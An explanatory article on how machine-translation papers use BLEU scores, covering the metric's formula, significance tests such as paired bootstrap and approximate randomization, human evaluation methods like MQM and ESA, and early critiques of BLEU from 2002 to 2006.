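# How machine-translation papers report BLEU: missing significance tests, missing human evaluation, and what the evidence shows

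## How a machine-translation paper supports a claim of improvement

Researchers who propose a new method for machine translation, the use of software to translate text from one human language into another, need to show that it works better than earlier ones. Since 2002 most of them have relied on BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a system's output shares with a human translation of the same text, called the reference translation. Once someone has paid for the reference, a program can score any number of systems against it at almost no cost. Human evaluation, in which people rate or rank the output or mark its errors, takes hours of paid work every time.

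Many papers therefore claim an improvement from a BLEU difference alone, without a significance test or human judgments of which translation is better. A significance test calculates how often a difference this large would arise by chance if the two systems were equally good.

### From two scores to a claim

The researchers train two systems on a large collection of sentences and their translations. One is the baseline, the existing system that the new method should beat, and the other includes the new method. Both systems then translate a fixed test set of source sentences, often one to three thousand, that the researchers kept out of training. A program compares each system's output with the reference translations and gives each system one BLEU score. The researchers report both scores in a table and conclude from the difference that the method helps.

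Suppose a paper reports 27.4 BLEU for its new system and 26.9 for the baseline. These scores describe two files of text, but the paper's conclusion is about a method, and readers will expect it to hold for other sentences and other training runs. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *To Ship or Not to Ship* that researchers and companies mostly use automatic scores to choose between two systems when they claim a new state of the art, decide whether to publish or decide what to deploy. Yet Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) observed in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* that the field had no clear prerequisites for a valid comparison. The hypothetical paper's claim depends on five inferences, any of which can fail even if the other four hold.

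A claim of improvement assumes, among other things, that the BLEU gap is not an accident of the test sentences. Another two thousand sentences from the same newspapers would have given both systems different scores, and in some samples the baseline might have scored higher. Kocmi (2022), in the lecture slides *MT Evaluation*, gives 0.5 BLEU, the same gap as in the invented example, as a difference that could be due to randomness. A significance test checks for this, usually by paired bootstrap resampling, which redraws the test set many times, or approximate randomization, which swaps the two systems' outputs at random. It requires only the two output files and the references.

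Such a test compares only the two trained systems, so it can't show whether the gap is an accident of the training run. A neural network starts training from random numbers and processes the data in random order, and a setting called the random seed controls both. Even a fixed seed does not guarantee the same result. In *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024), English–Irish systems trained with the same seed, but with two versions of the same program on two different machines, differed by 1.2 BLEU in one direction and 1.0 in the other. Both differences are at least twice the invented gap, though no new method was involved.

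The size of this noise varies a good deal. *A Call for Prudent Choice of Subword Merge Operations* (2019) reports four runs per configuration for translation between Arabic and English, and the configurations ranked in roughly the same order in each run. Two studies from 2026, neither clearly about translation, compared the noise from training with the noise from the choice of test items. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found the two similar in size, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the training noise about twice as large.

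Researchers can check whether a gain exceeds the variation between training runs by training each system several times and comparing the two groups of scores. If five baseline runs scored between 26.4 and 27.5, a single new run at 27.4 would not be evidence of an improvement. Reruns multiply the computation required, so the 2019 study limited them to one architecture and one language pair. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022), an opinion piece, calls it risky to compare systems on score distributions that come from varying the seed alone. Other settings also affect the result, and varying only the seed leaves them untested.

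The two scores must also be calculated in the same way. BLEU depends on how the scoring program splits text into words and whether it distinguishes capital from lowercase letters. When Marie and colleagues lowercased one system's output and its references, the score rose from 25.5 to 26.9, although the wording was unchanged. The risk of a mismatch is greatest when researchers copy a score from an earlier paper without rerunning the earlier system. If the 26.9 in the invented case came from a paper that kept capitals, and the new system was scored on lowercased text, the difference in scoring could account for the whole gap. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring both outputs themselves with one program, such as SacreBLEU, which computes BLEU in a fixed way and prints a signature of its settings.

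Even if the 0.5-point gap is real, the new method may not have caused it. The new system may also have had more training data, or its developers may have spent longer tuning it. To rule this out, researchers retrain the baseline on the same prepared data and change only the method. A strong baseline helps, because a method that adds half a point to a poorly tuned system may add nothing to a good one.

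Finally, the higher score has to mean a better translation, which the other four inferences cannot establish. For example, at the 2020 edition of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, the NiuTrans system scored 26.6 BLEU on Japanese–English and the Tohoku-AIP-NTT system scored 25.5. Marie and colleagues found this lead, which is more than twice as large as the one in the invented example, to be statistically significant. But the two systems scored almost the same on chrF, which counts shared character sequences instead of word sequences, and Tohoku-AIP-NTT came first in WMT's human evaluation.

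Human evaluation can check whether a higher BLEU score reflects better translation. A second automatic metric is a cheap but partial substitute, and is most useful when it works differently from BLEU. String-based metrics such as BLEU, chrF and TER compare the characters or words of the output with the reference. They work for any language and anyone can trace how a score was calculated, but they give little credit for a correct paraphrase. Trained metrics such as COMET use a neural network, usually trained on human ratings. They handle paraphrase better and tend to agree more with human judges, but they cover fewer languages and their scores are hard to explain.

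### What human evaluation involves

"Human evaluation" covers several procedures, which differ in price and in what a reader can conclude from them. WMT's first two campaigns, in 2006 and 2007, asked for separate scores for adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it is grammatical). In 2008 the conference switched to ranking, in which an annotator puts several translations of one sentence in order. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking took less effort and that annotators agreed with each other more. But ranking yields only an order, so annotators in the invented case could prefer the new system on most sentences even if both systems were terrible. When there are many systems, annotators can compare only a few outputs at a time. A system that happens to appear next to strong competitors then looks worse than it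 is, and the organisers need a statistical model to correct for that.

Direct assessment (DA) replaced ranking at WMT in 2017. Annotators score each translation from 0 to 100, which is quick and requires no training in error analysis. In the Microsoft campaigns that Kocmi and colleagues describe, the company drew about 500 sentences from a test set, had two to four systems translate them, and paid bilingual annotators to score the results against the source text. Each annotator rated about 200 translations, so a comparison of two systems took five people. Every system translated the same sentences, and each annotator rated equal numbers from each system, so that easy sentences or harsh annotators would not bias the comparison. The averages still need their own significance test. DA scores vary a lot between annotators, and the usual remedy is to collect more scores.

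Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) bases the score on a list of errors instead of an overall impression. In the version developed in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators read the whole document, highlight each error, and label it with a category (such as accuracy, fluency or terminology) and a severity. Each major error adds 5 points to the score and each minor one adds 1, except that a minor punctuation error adds 0.1 and a segment too garbled to analyse adds 25. A sentence with one mistranslated verb (major) and two awkward phrases (minor) would score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, where 0 is perfect.

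Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) results can differ sharply from those of cheaper methods. Freitag and colleagues had professionals use MQM to re-annotate ten Chinese–English translations from WMT 2020, two of them by humans. The original WMT crowd workers had rated nine of the ten and ranked a human translation last. The professionals' annotations ranked both human translations above every machine translation. MQM also shows what kinds of mistakes a system makes, which an overall score cannot. However, Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM annotation can cost up to about ten times as much as a direct assessment (DA) score, and some languages have no trained annotators.

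Error span annotation (ESA), which the same 2024 paper introduced, is a compromise. Annotators mark each error as minor or major without assigning a category, then score the segment from 0 to 100 while viewing their markings. The study collected both ESA and MQM annotations of English–German output from WMT 2023. The typical annotator needed 34 seconds per paragraph for ESA and 49 for MQM, and the MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA annotators. ESA and the new MQM annotations each agreed with WMT's own MQM ratings on which system was better in 94.9% of system pairs.

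The same experiment shows that human scores should not be treated as exact. WMT's original annotators had marked 3.37 errors per segment, while those who repeated the MQM exercise marked 0.53, even though the two groups mostly agreed on which system was better. The same people therefore have to rate both a paper's baseline and its new system. Copying a human score from earlier work is no safer than copying a BLEU score.

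At these speeds, rating 500 paragraphs from each of the two invented systems would take about nine and a half hours with ESA, or thirteen and a half with MQM at double pay. Real campaigns vary more than that. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, the average time per segment ran from 23 seconds for English–Ukrainian to 101 for English–Italian, so the same job could take from 6 to 28 hours. Setting up the software is another obstacle. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) asked five researchers to get a small evaluation running in Appraise, the tool long used at WMT. Two failed, and the average time was 25 minutes, against 11 with their own tool. A funded laboratory could manage all this, but it is far more trouble than running a BLEU script.

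The newest variant, contrastive ESA, goes back to showing annotators several translations of a document side by side, but they still mark errors and score each translation separately. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested it on English–Japanese in *Contrastive ESA*. Showing three translations together cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. It also reduced the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17, still a wide margin on a 100-point scale.

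### WMT and its public data

WMT began as a workshop in 2006 and became a conference in 2016. It is built around shared tasks, which work like open competitions. For the general translation task, the organisers collect new source texts, research groups and companies submit their systems' translations by a deadline, and annotators rate them. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 36 systems that participants submitted and 24 large language models and online services that the organisers added. People judged the output for half of the 30 language pairs, mostly with ESA, and a typical pair received more than 7,000 annotations. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned contrastive human evaluation of every submitted system except obviously broken ones.

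WMT's organisers publish the source texts, the references, the systems' translations and the human ratings, which is why so much of what researchers know about BLEU comes from WMT. Someone who doubts the invented paper has only two numbers to work with. Unless the paper comes with its output files, nobody else can run the missing significance test, compute another metric or show the translations to a translator. Anyone can do all three with WMT data, even years later, as with the re-annotations of 2020 and 2023 output described above. Since 2008, a separate WMT task has also used the ratings to test automatic metrics by measuring how closely each one follows human judgement.

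WMT's comparisons only partly resemble those in an ordinary research paper. WMT entries come from different teams and differ in dozens of ways, whereas a paper usually compares two versions of one system, which are probably closer in quality. The ratings also vary in reliability. In 2025 the correlation between annotators who scored the same items was 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic and 0.17 for English–Maasai. The Microsoft collection is closer to what papers do, since many of its pairs compare a strong baseline with a candidate improvement. It is also much larger, with 2.3 million ratings of 4,380 systems, compared with about 170 systems a year in WMT's metrics task. But Microsoft's test sets are proprietary, so Kocmi and colleagues could release only the ratings and metric scores, and outsiders cannot rescore the translations with a newer metric.

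## 2002 to 2006: BLEU becomes the standard measure and meets its first critics

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2001) at IBM proposed BLEU in *Bleu* as a faster check than human evaluation. They complained that a human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily and needed to tell good ideas from bad ones just as quickly. The conference version, *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), received a Test-of-Time award in 2018.

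### The calculation

BLEU works with n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each length from one to four, it calculates a precision, which is the share of the n-grams in the system's output that also occur in the reference translation. Papineni and colleagues reasoned that single-word matches show that the content is right, while longer matches show that the text is fluent.

Simply counting the n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference can give a bad translation a high score. In the BLEU paper's example, the output is the word "the" repeated seven times, and the reference is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so the precision would be 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference (or, if there are several references, in the one that contains it most often). The reference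 contains "the" twice, so the precision drops to 2/7.

Matching longer word sequences separates good translations from bad ones more sharply than matching single words. For one Chinese sentence, a decent translation beginning "It is a guide to action" matched three reference translations on 17 of its 18 words and 10 of its 17 two-word sequences. A garbled translation containing the phrase "hearing the activity guidebook" matched them on 8 of its 14 words but only 1 of its 13 two-word sequences.

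For each n-gram length from one to four words, BLEU adds up the clipped matches across the whole test set and divides by the total number of n-grams of that length in the output, rather than averaging sentence scores. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄, which are then multiplied. If sentences were scored separately, many would get zero because they share no four-word sequence with the reference. Coughlin noted in *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* (2003) that even a three-word sentence identical to its reference would get zero on its own.

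BLEU combines the four precisions by taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Precision falls roughly exponentially as the word sequences get longer, so an ordinary average would depend mostly on the precision for single words.

Precision also favours short output. The two-word output "of the" can have perfect precision for one-word and two-word sequences. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, BP, instead of the usual remedy of also measuring recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. With several references, recall can reward worse output, since "I always invariably perpetually do" covers more of their words than the correct "I always do". BLEU multiplies the mean by BP, which depends on c, the number of words in the whole output, and r, the number in the reference. With several references, r counts only the one closest in length to the output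 for each sentence.

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU has no separate penalty for output that is too long, because the extra words already lower the precisions. Scores originally ran from 0 to 1 and are now commonly multiplied by 100.

For example, a system might have precisions of 0.60, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.14 and produce 9,500 words where the reference has 10,000. The product of the precisions is 0.006468, and its fourth root is 0.2836. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 10,000/9,500) = exp(−0.0526) = 0.9487. The BLEU score is 100 × 0.9487 × 0.2836, or about 26.9.

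That is also the baseline's score in the invented paper above, and a small change would raise it to the new system's 27.4. Raising p₄ from 0.14 to 0.15 would be enough if nothing else changed. So would 170 more words of output with the same four precisions, because the brevity penalty would shrink. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell these cases apart.

### How IBM tested the score

Papineni and colleagues compared five English translations of about 500 sentences from 40 Chinese news stories. Three came from commercial systems, one from a person without native proficiency in either language, and one from a native English speaker. The test set also had two professional reference translations.

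To test whether the differences could be due to the choice of sentences, the researchers split the text into 20 blocks of 25 sentences and scored every translation on every block. They then calculated a paired t-statistic for each pair of neighbours in the ranking. This statistic is the average difference between the two translations' block scores, divided by the standard error of that average. A value of 1.7 or more was significant at the 95% level.

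| Translation | BLEU, whole test set | Average BLEU over 20 blocks | t-statistic against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 5.3 | 5.1 | – |
| System 2 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6 |
| System 3 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Non-native translator | 19.3 | 19.2 | 24 |
| Native English translator | 25.7 | 25.6 | 11 |

All four differences were clearly significant in the t-test, including the one-point gap between Systems 2 and 3. Because the scores were so low, though, that one point was a relative increase of 12%. Later researchers mostly replaced the t-test with bootstrap resampling or approximate randomization.

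For the human evaluation, the researchers drew 50 sentences at random from the test set. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States, none of them professional translators, rated all five translations of each sentence from 1 to 5. The English speakers considered only readability and fluency. They ranked the five translations in the same order as BLEU did, and preferred System 3 to System 2 by a small but significant 0.114 points. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

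Those correlations rest on only five data points. Two of these were human translations that scored far above the machines, so almost any measure that could distinguish human translations from the output of 2001 software would have correlated strongly. The agreement on Systems 2 and 3 is better evidence, but it covers only one pair of systems and one language direction. BLEU also placed the two human translators more than six points apart, while the Chinese speakers' ratings showed no significant difference between them.

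The experiment also showed how much the number of references affects the score. The native English translator's text scored 25.7 against two references and 34.7 against four. The three machine systems kept their order when the researchers picked one reference at random for each story, but the researchers had no significance figures for this test. They concluded that a single reference might be enough if the test set was large and the references came from more than one translator. Scoring against one reference later became common.

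The paper that introduced BLEU reported both a significance test and human judgements. It presented the score as an "understudy" to skilled judges, for use when developers needed quick or frequent evaluations. It assumed that the stylistic subtleties BLEU misses would remain small compared with the other problems of machine translation "for the foreseeable future", which was reasonable when systems scored below 10 against two references.

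### From an IBM proposal to the official measure

Government funding helped BLEU spread quickly. IBM presented the idea in July 2001 at a meeting of TIDES, a language-technology programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. DARPA then commissioned the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a scoring program based on IBM's work, according to *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Doddington, 2002). NIST made the program publicly available, and the program's score became the primary measure for translation research in TIDES.

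Doddington checked BLEU against human ratings from 1994 for translations from French, Spanish and Japanese, and from 2001 for Chinese. The correlations were above 0.9 for machine translations, except for the fluency of systems translating from Japanese, which were all close in quality. The correlation was much lower among professional translators. Doddington suggested that differences between professionals are too subtle for n-gram counts to capture. In *Machine Translation Evaluation*, Papineni (2002) reported correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 for translation into English from Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish, and called BLEU "cheap, fast, and good". He also mixed human and machine translations to cover a wide range of quality.

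Doddington proposed a variant of BLEU, the NIST score, which gives more weight to rare n-grams and takes an arithmetic average instead of a geometric one. It correlated better than BLEU with human ratings of adequacy on all four collections, and NIST planned to use it. But the official results that NIST (2005) published three years later ranked systems by BLEU.

Human judgement became less visible in the published results. NIST (2002) planned to measure performance with both human assessments and n-gram scores. NIST (2006) still used human assessment, along with three other automatic metrics, but the official public results contained only BLEU scores.

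The best early evidence for relying on BLEU came from Microsoft. Coughlin used human evaluations that the company had collected over two years. These included 62 comparisons in which Microsoft's system and either a rival or an older version translated the same sentences. In 59 of the 62 (95%), BLEU gave the higher score to the system that the human raters preferred. In two of the three exceptions, the raters' average scores differed by less than 0.01 on a four-point scale. The comparisons were similar to those researchers make in papers, and the test sets were small, mostly 250 sentences.

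The result may not hold for other texts, however. Nearly all the comparisons used Microsoft manuals and support documents, whose editors enforced a consistent style and vocabulary, so a good translation was likely to resemble the reference. The raters also saw only one reference and never the source text. Coughlin suspected that they were looking for shared wording. Of the English–Spanish translations with a perfect average rating, 69% were identical to the reference. She described such raters as "expensive, slow versions of BLEU". If she was right, the raters and BLEU agreed partly because both were measuring how closely the wording matched the reference.

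### Early doubts

Culy and Riehemann (2003), in *The Limits of N-Gram Translation Evaluation Metrics*, used literary translation to show BLEU's weakness with paraphrase. They scored professional German translations of the Bible and *Tom Sawyer*, and some machine translations scored higher than some of the professional ones. They advised caution with n-gram scores in formal evaluations but still considered them valuable during development.

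In *Evaluation of Machine Translation and its Evaluation*, Turian, Shen and Melamed (2003) also questioned the human ratings. Judges agreed poorly with one another in the NIST data they studied. The worst pair had both rated 227 sentences for adequacy, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.019, which is almost no agreement. On the Chinese–English texts, a simple measure that combined precision and recall for single words ranked the systems more accurately than BLEU. The researchers attributed this to the systems' poor handling of English word order, which made longer matches a poor guide to quality. They concluded that automatic measures were even less reliable than inconsistent human judges.

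The amount of text explains part of the conflict with the IBM results. Turian and colleagues measured agreement with human judgments on samples of 1 to 50 sentences, because they wanted a score that would help developers find individual mistakes. BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, and Coughlin found much stronger agreement on collections of more than 500 sentences. Turian and colleagues also found that human judges disagree with each other. That finding does not depend on the amount of text, and it made human evaluation a less obvious alternative.

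### The 2006 critique

The broadest challenge came from *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), by Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn of the University of Edinburgh. They observed that conference papers routinely claimed better translation based on higher BLEU scores, without showing any example translations. They argued that a higher score was neither sufficient nor necessary for a real improvement.

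Their argument that it is not sufficient starts from word order. BLEU checks whether an n-gram occurs in the reference but not where. One machine translation from their data, about a prisoner's flight to Florida, has 18 words and punctuation marks and shares 10 two-word sequences with its references. Cutting the sentence between two neighbouring words loses no match if that pair appears in no reference. Making all such cuts leaves eight pieces: "Appeared calm", "when", "he was", "taken", "to the American plane", a comma, "which will" and "to Miami, Florida" with its full stop. Every matching sequence of two or more words lies inside one of these pieces, so reordering them cannot lower the score. A version that begins "which will he was, when taken" scores at least as well as the original, which would score about 42 BLEU if it were the whole test set.

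In general, a sentence of k words with b matching two-word sequences has k − b such pieces, which can be arranged in (k − b)! ways. In this example, that is 8!, or 40,320. For some sentences from one of the best systems of 2005, the number exceeded 10⁷³. Words that match nothing can also be swapped for others without lowering the score. For example, "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken".

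Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledged that this point is theoretical. No translation system shuffles its output at random, and fewer versions share a score as the output gets closer to the reference. But with so many versions sharing a score, people are unlikely to find them all equally good. To show that the problem also occurs in practice, they presented two comparisons of BLEU scores with human ratings.

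#### The NIST evaluation of 2005

The paper compared BLEU with human ratings of adequacy and fluency for seven Arabic–English entries. The entry that people rated highest ranked sixth on BLEU. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy ratings among the other six entries (R² = 0.87), but only 14% when that entry was included. For fluency, the figure fell from 74% to 0.2%.

The unusual entry, from a company called Linear B, was partly human work. Callison-Burch's *Linear B System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation Exercise* describes how English speakers who knew no Arabic either corrected the output of Edinburgh's system or chose among possible translations of each phrase and edited the result. In the NIST results, Edinburgh's automatic entry scored 39.7 BLEU, Linear B 43.0 and Google 51.3.

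A better translation may not get a higher BLEU score, as one pair of translations shows. In the reference translation, an Iranian minister would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. Linear B's version used "will not attend" for the boycott and "interfering" instead of "meddling", and the judges gave it fours and fives. A rival system's version left out the boycott, and the judges gave it twos and threes, although it had more single words that matched the reference (27 against 24) and nearly as many matching four-word sequences (10 against 12).

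The large change in correlation depends on a single entry, Linear B, which Callison-Burch had helped produce, and he had planned in advance to compare its BLEU and human rankings. NIST also warned that Linear B was not directly comparable with the other entries, since its editors could use a search engine and knew about events after the cut-off date for training data. That was a good reason to keep it out of the competition, but it is a weaker objection to the critique, because BLEU is supposed to measure the quality of a text however someone produced it. The other six entries were all statistical systems of the same kind, with the same training data, and most had used BLEU to adjust their settings. The high correlation among them therefore offered little assurance that BLEU would agree with human judges on other kinds of translation.

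#### Rule-based against statistical systems

The second comparison involved only automatic systems. Systran, a commercial product, translated with hand-written rules, while statistical systems learned which phrases correspond from large collections of translated text. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained one statistical French–English system on all the European Parliament records then available, 14 to 15 million words per language. They trained another on 1/64 of that data and chose it because it scored slightly higher than Systran on BLEU. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that Systran's translations were far better than its BLEU score suggested.

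Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, found the same bias in the first WMT campaign, with more systems and a new group of judges. On German–English parliamentary text, Systran scored 15.9 BLEU, the lowest of ten systems. The University of Montreal's statistical system scored 24.6, almost nine points more, yet their adequacy ratings were nearly equal (−0.05 and −0.01, where zero is the average of the translations a judge saw together). The University of Valencia's system beat Systran by more than two BLEU points, but the judges rated its adequacy clearly the lowest, at −0.55.

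The bias was weaker on political commentary, which differed from the statistical systems' training data. Systran came first on English–French commentary in both BLEU and human ratings. Koehn and Monz suspected that statistical systems gained on parliamentary text by learning its exact jargon, which raises BLEU scores but which human judges do not insist on. This could not explain the whole bias, since Systran still did worse on BLEU than in the human ratings for French–English commentary.

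#### The uses that the critics accepted

Callison-Burch and colleagues still accepted BLEU for tracking broad, incremental changes to one system, for comparing systems that work in similar ways, and, until a better metric was available, for automatically adjusting a system's settings. They rejected it for comparing radically different systems and for measuring improvements that occur rarely in the test set or involve aspects of translation that BLEU models poorly.

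Most researchers at the time could continue much as before under these rules, because they were comparing a statistical baseline with a modified version of it. The last two exclusions were more demanding. A method that corrects an occasional but serious mistake, such as choosing the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, might help readers but hardly affect the score. The critics suggested revisiting some earlier work on word senses and grammar that had failed to raise BLEU, this time using human evaluation focused on the problem it addressed. Researchers who insisted on BLEU gains could therefore miss real improvements as well as report false ones.

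### Why the field kept BLEU

The most obvious reason for BLEU's adoption was that it saved time and money. Once the reference translations existed, scoring a system took seconds, whereas the human evaluation at WMT in 2006 took about 180 hours of work by volunteers, whom the organisers had no money to pay. BLEU also gave researchers clear differences between systems more often, although these were not necessarily differences in quality. It separated about three quarters of the system pairs with statistical confidence, while the human ratings separated only about half, largely because BLEU was computed on 3,064 sentences per system and people supplied only 300 to 400 judgements of each kind.

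BLEU was also repeatable, since the program always returns the same score for the same files and settings. At WMT, individual human judges' average adequacy ratings ranged from 2.56 to 4.13 on a five-point scale, and nearly all the judges reported trouble keeping a consistent standard. NIST described BLEU's main benefit as "quick, inexpensive, and repeatable" evaluation, but warned that the score could not distinguish subtle differences between high-quality translations.

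By then researchers were using BLEU to build systems. A common procedure, minimum error rate training, tried many combinations of a system's settings and kept the one with the highest BLEU score on a sample text. People could not have rated the output of every trial. As a result, many systems had already been optimised for BLEU before they were compared on it in an evaluation.

As more papers reported BLEU, researchers had more reason to use it, since scores on a different metric could be compared with few earlier results. Marie and colleagues suggest that researchers ignored newer metrics to keep their results comparable, or because differences in BLEU seemed easier to interpret than differences in an unfamiliar score. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a doctoral thesis, states that until recently virtually all machine-translation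 papers used BLEU as their primary metric. It still treats the score as essential for relating new research to old, although later measurements showed that BLEU agrees less well with human judges on high-quality translations.

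## 2004 to 2020: Testing whether a BLEU difference is due to chance

In 2006, critics questioned whether a higher BLEU score means a better translation. Other researchers had already begun to study the narrower question of whether the higher-scoring system would also score higher on other sentences from the same kind of text. The standard formulas for this do not work for BLEU, so researchers turned to tests that reuse one test set thousands of times. Marie and colleagues later found that a growing number of papers still relied on BLEU differences without testing whether they were due to chance.

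### Why BLEU needs resampling

Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, started from a simpler measure. Suppose a judge marks 30 of 100 translations as correct. The best estimate of the system's true success rate is 30%, and the margin of error at the 95% level is

margin = t × s / √n

where n is the number of sentences, s is the standard deviation of their individual scores, and t is a constant that depends on n (about 1.98 for 100 sentences). Each translation here scores 1 or 0, so s is 0.46 and the margin is 1.98 × 0.46 / 10 = 0.09. The true rate probably lies between 21% and 39%.

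This formula works only if the overall score is the average of the sentence scores. BLEU is not such an average, because it pools its counts over the whole test set. Suppose a system matches the reference on 4 of 5 two-word sequences in a short sentence and on 2 of 20 in a long one. The average of the two precisions, 80% and 10%, is 45%, but the pooled precision is 6/25, or 24%. The effect of one sentence on the score therefore depends on all the others, and no simple formula gives the margin of error.

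The IBM researchers had worked around this with their t-test on blocks of sentences. Some later metrics avoid the problem. COMET, for example, averages sentence scores, so researchers can use an ordinary t-test, as *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) points out.

### Paired bootstrap resampling

Researchers could measure the role of chance directly if they had a thousand new test sets, but someone would have to translate them all. Koehn instead drew the new test sets from the old one, using a statistical method called bootstrap resampling. A few earlier translation papers had hinted at using it without explaining how.

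Take the invented paper from the start, with system A at 27.4 BLEU, baseline B at 26.9, and a test set of 2,000 sentences. The test works as follows:

1. For each sentence, the program stores the counts that BLEU needs from each system's output: matching and total word sequences of each length, and the lengths of the output and the reference.
2. It draws 2,000 sentences at random from the 2,000, putting each one back before the next draw. Some sentences come up two or three times, and about 37% do not come up at all.
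3. It adds up the stored counts for the drawn sentences and calculates a BLEU score for A and another for B.
4. It records which system scored higher.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4, usually 1,000 times.

If A wins in 962 of the 1,000 resamples, its share is 96.2%, which is above 95%, so Koehn would conclude that A is better "with 95% statistical significance". The p-value, the estimated probability of such a result if A were no better than B, is 38/1,000, or 0.038.

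However, A's lead would not be significant under another common convention. Koehn's rule is one-sided and lets B win up to 5% of the comparisons. Many researchers instead calculate a 95% confidence interval for the gap by dropping the 25 lowest and the 25 highest of the 1,000 differences. B won 38 times, so 13 of its wins would remain and the interval would include zero. A paper that reports a borderline p-value should state which version of the test it used.

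The test is called "paired" because both systems are scored on the same sentences in every resample. A resample with many difficult sentences tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect on the difference between them cancels out.

The procedure has hardly changed since 2004. For example, *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair* (2026) used 1,000 resamples of a 371-sentence test set to assess a word-order component. It reports a gain of 3.72 BLEU in one translation direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.16 to 4.30. The interval is more useful than a p-value alone because it also gives a range for the size of the gain.

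### How often Koehn's test was right

To check the significance test, Koehn needed many systems and a test set large enough that he could treat its scores as the true ones. The records of the European Parliament exist in 11 languages, so he trained the same software to translate into English from each of the other ten. He treated the results as competing systems, because each could translate the same sentence and be scored against the same English reference. On 30,000 sentences, the Spanish system scored 28.9 BLEU, the Portuguese 27.4 and the Danish 26.9.

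Koehn then divided the 30,000 sentences into small test sets and ran the paired bootstrap on each. The table shows how often the test correctly identified the better system at the 95% level.

| Comparison | Gap on 30,000 sentences | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese over Danish | 0.5 | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| Spanish over Portuguese | 1.5 | 60% | 84% | 100% |
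| Spanish over Danish | 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| Danish over German | 4.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 300 sentences, the test picked the wrong system only once in 900 comparisons, when it favoured Danish over Portuguese. Koehn made 4,140 comparisons across all nine pairs and all test set sizes. In these, a system that won between 95% and 97.9% of the resamples was truly better 98% of the time, while one that won between 50% and 59.9% was better only 52% of the time.

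These figures are encouraging, but every pair of systems in the experiment had a real gap of at least half a BLEU point. It therefore can't show how often the test would find a difference between two equal systems, which is the error the 5% threshold is supposed to limit. The experiment also defined the better system only by its higher BLEU score on the full 30,000 sentences.

Koehn found that the choice of sentences mattered too. The Spanish system's scores ranged from 21 to 37 on blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 on sets of sentences spread across the whole text. Neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic and style, so they are similarly easy or hard to translate. The bootstrap draws sentences as if they were unrelated, so it can understate the uncertainty if a test set consists of a few long documents.

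### Approximate randomization

Riezler and Maxwell (2005) worried in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT* that researchers were accepting weak evidence, because some papers reported gains as small as 0.3 BLEU at confidence levels as low as 70%. They recommended stricter thresholds and a different test, approximate randomization.

The test assumes that A and B are equally good, so either system could just as well have produced either translation of a given sentence. For each sentence in the test set, the program swaps the two translations with a probability of one half. This creates two mixed outputs, each with about half its sentences from A and half from B. The program calculates both BLEU scores, records the absolute difference, and starts again from the original outputs.

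After R shuffles, c of them will have produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The p-value is then

p = (c + 1) / (R + 1)

If 40 of 999 shuffles produce a gap of 0.5 BLEU or more, p is 41/1,000, or 0.041. Adding 1 to both counts includes the original arrangement among the possible ones. A test set of 2,000 sentences has 2²⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, far too many to try, which is why the test is called "approximate".

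Riezler and Maxwell argued on theoretical grounds that randomization needs fewer assumptions than the bootstrap. The bootstrap assumes that the test set is representative of all the text the systems might translate. If the resampled scores have a differently shaped distribution from scores on truly new test sets, the bootstrap may find a difference where none exists. Randomization does not need this assumption, but its result strictly applies only to the sentences in the test set.

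Riezler and Maxwell also compared the bootstrap and randomization tests on real output. They built six versions of a system that were meant to be equally good and differed only in which of several redundant features they used. They then compared the first version with each of the others on NIST, a variant of BLEU. At a significance threshold of 0.015, chosen to allow for the five comparisons, there were three false differences with the bootstrap and none with randomization. Later papers often cited this as proof that the bootstrap was too lenient.

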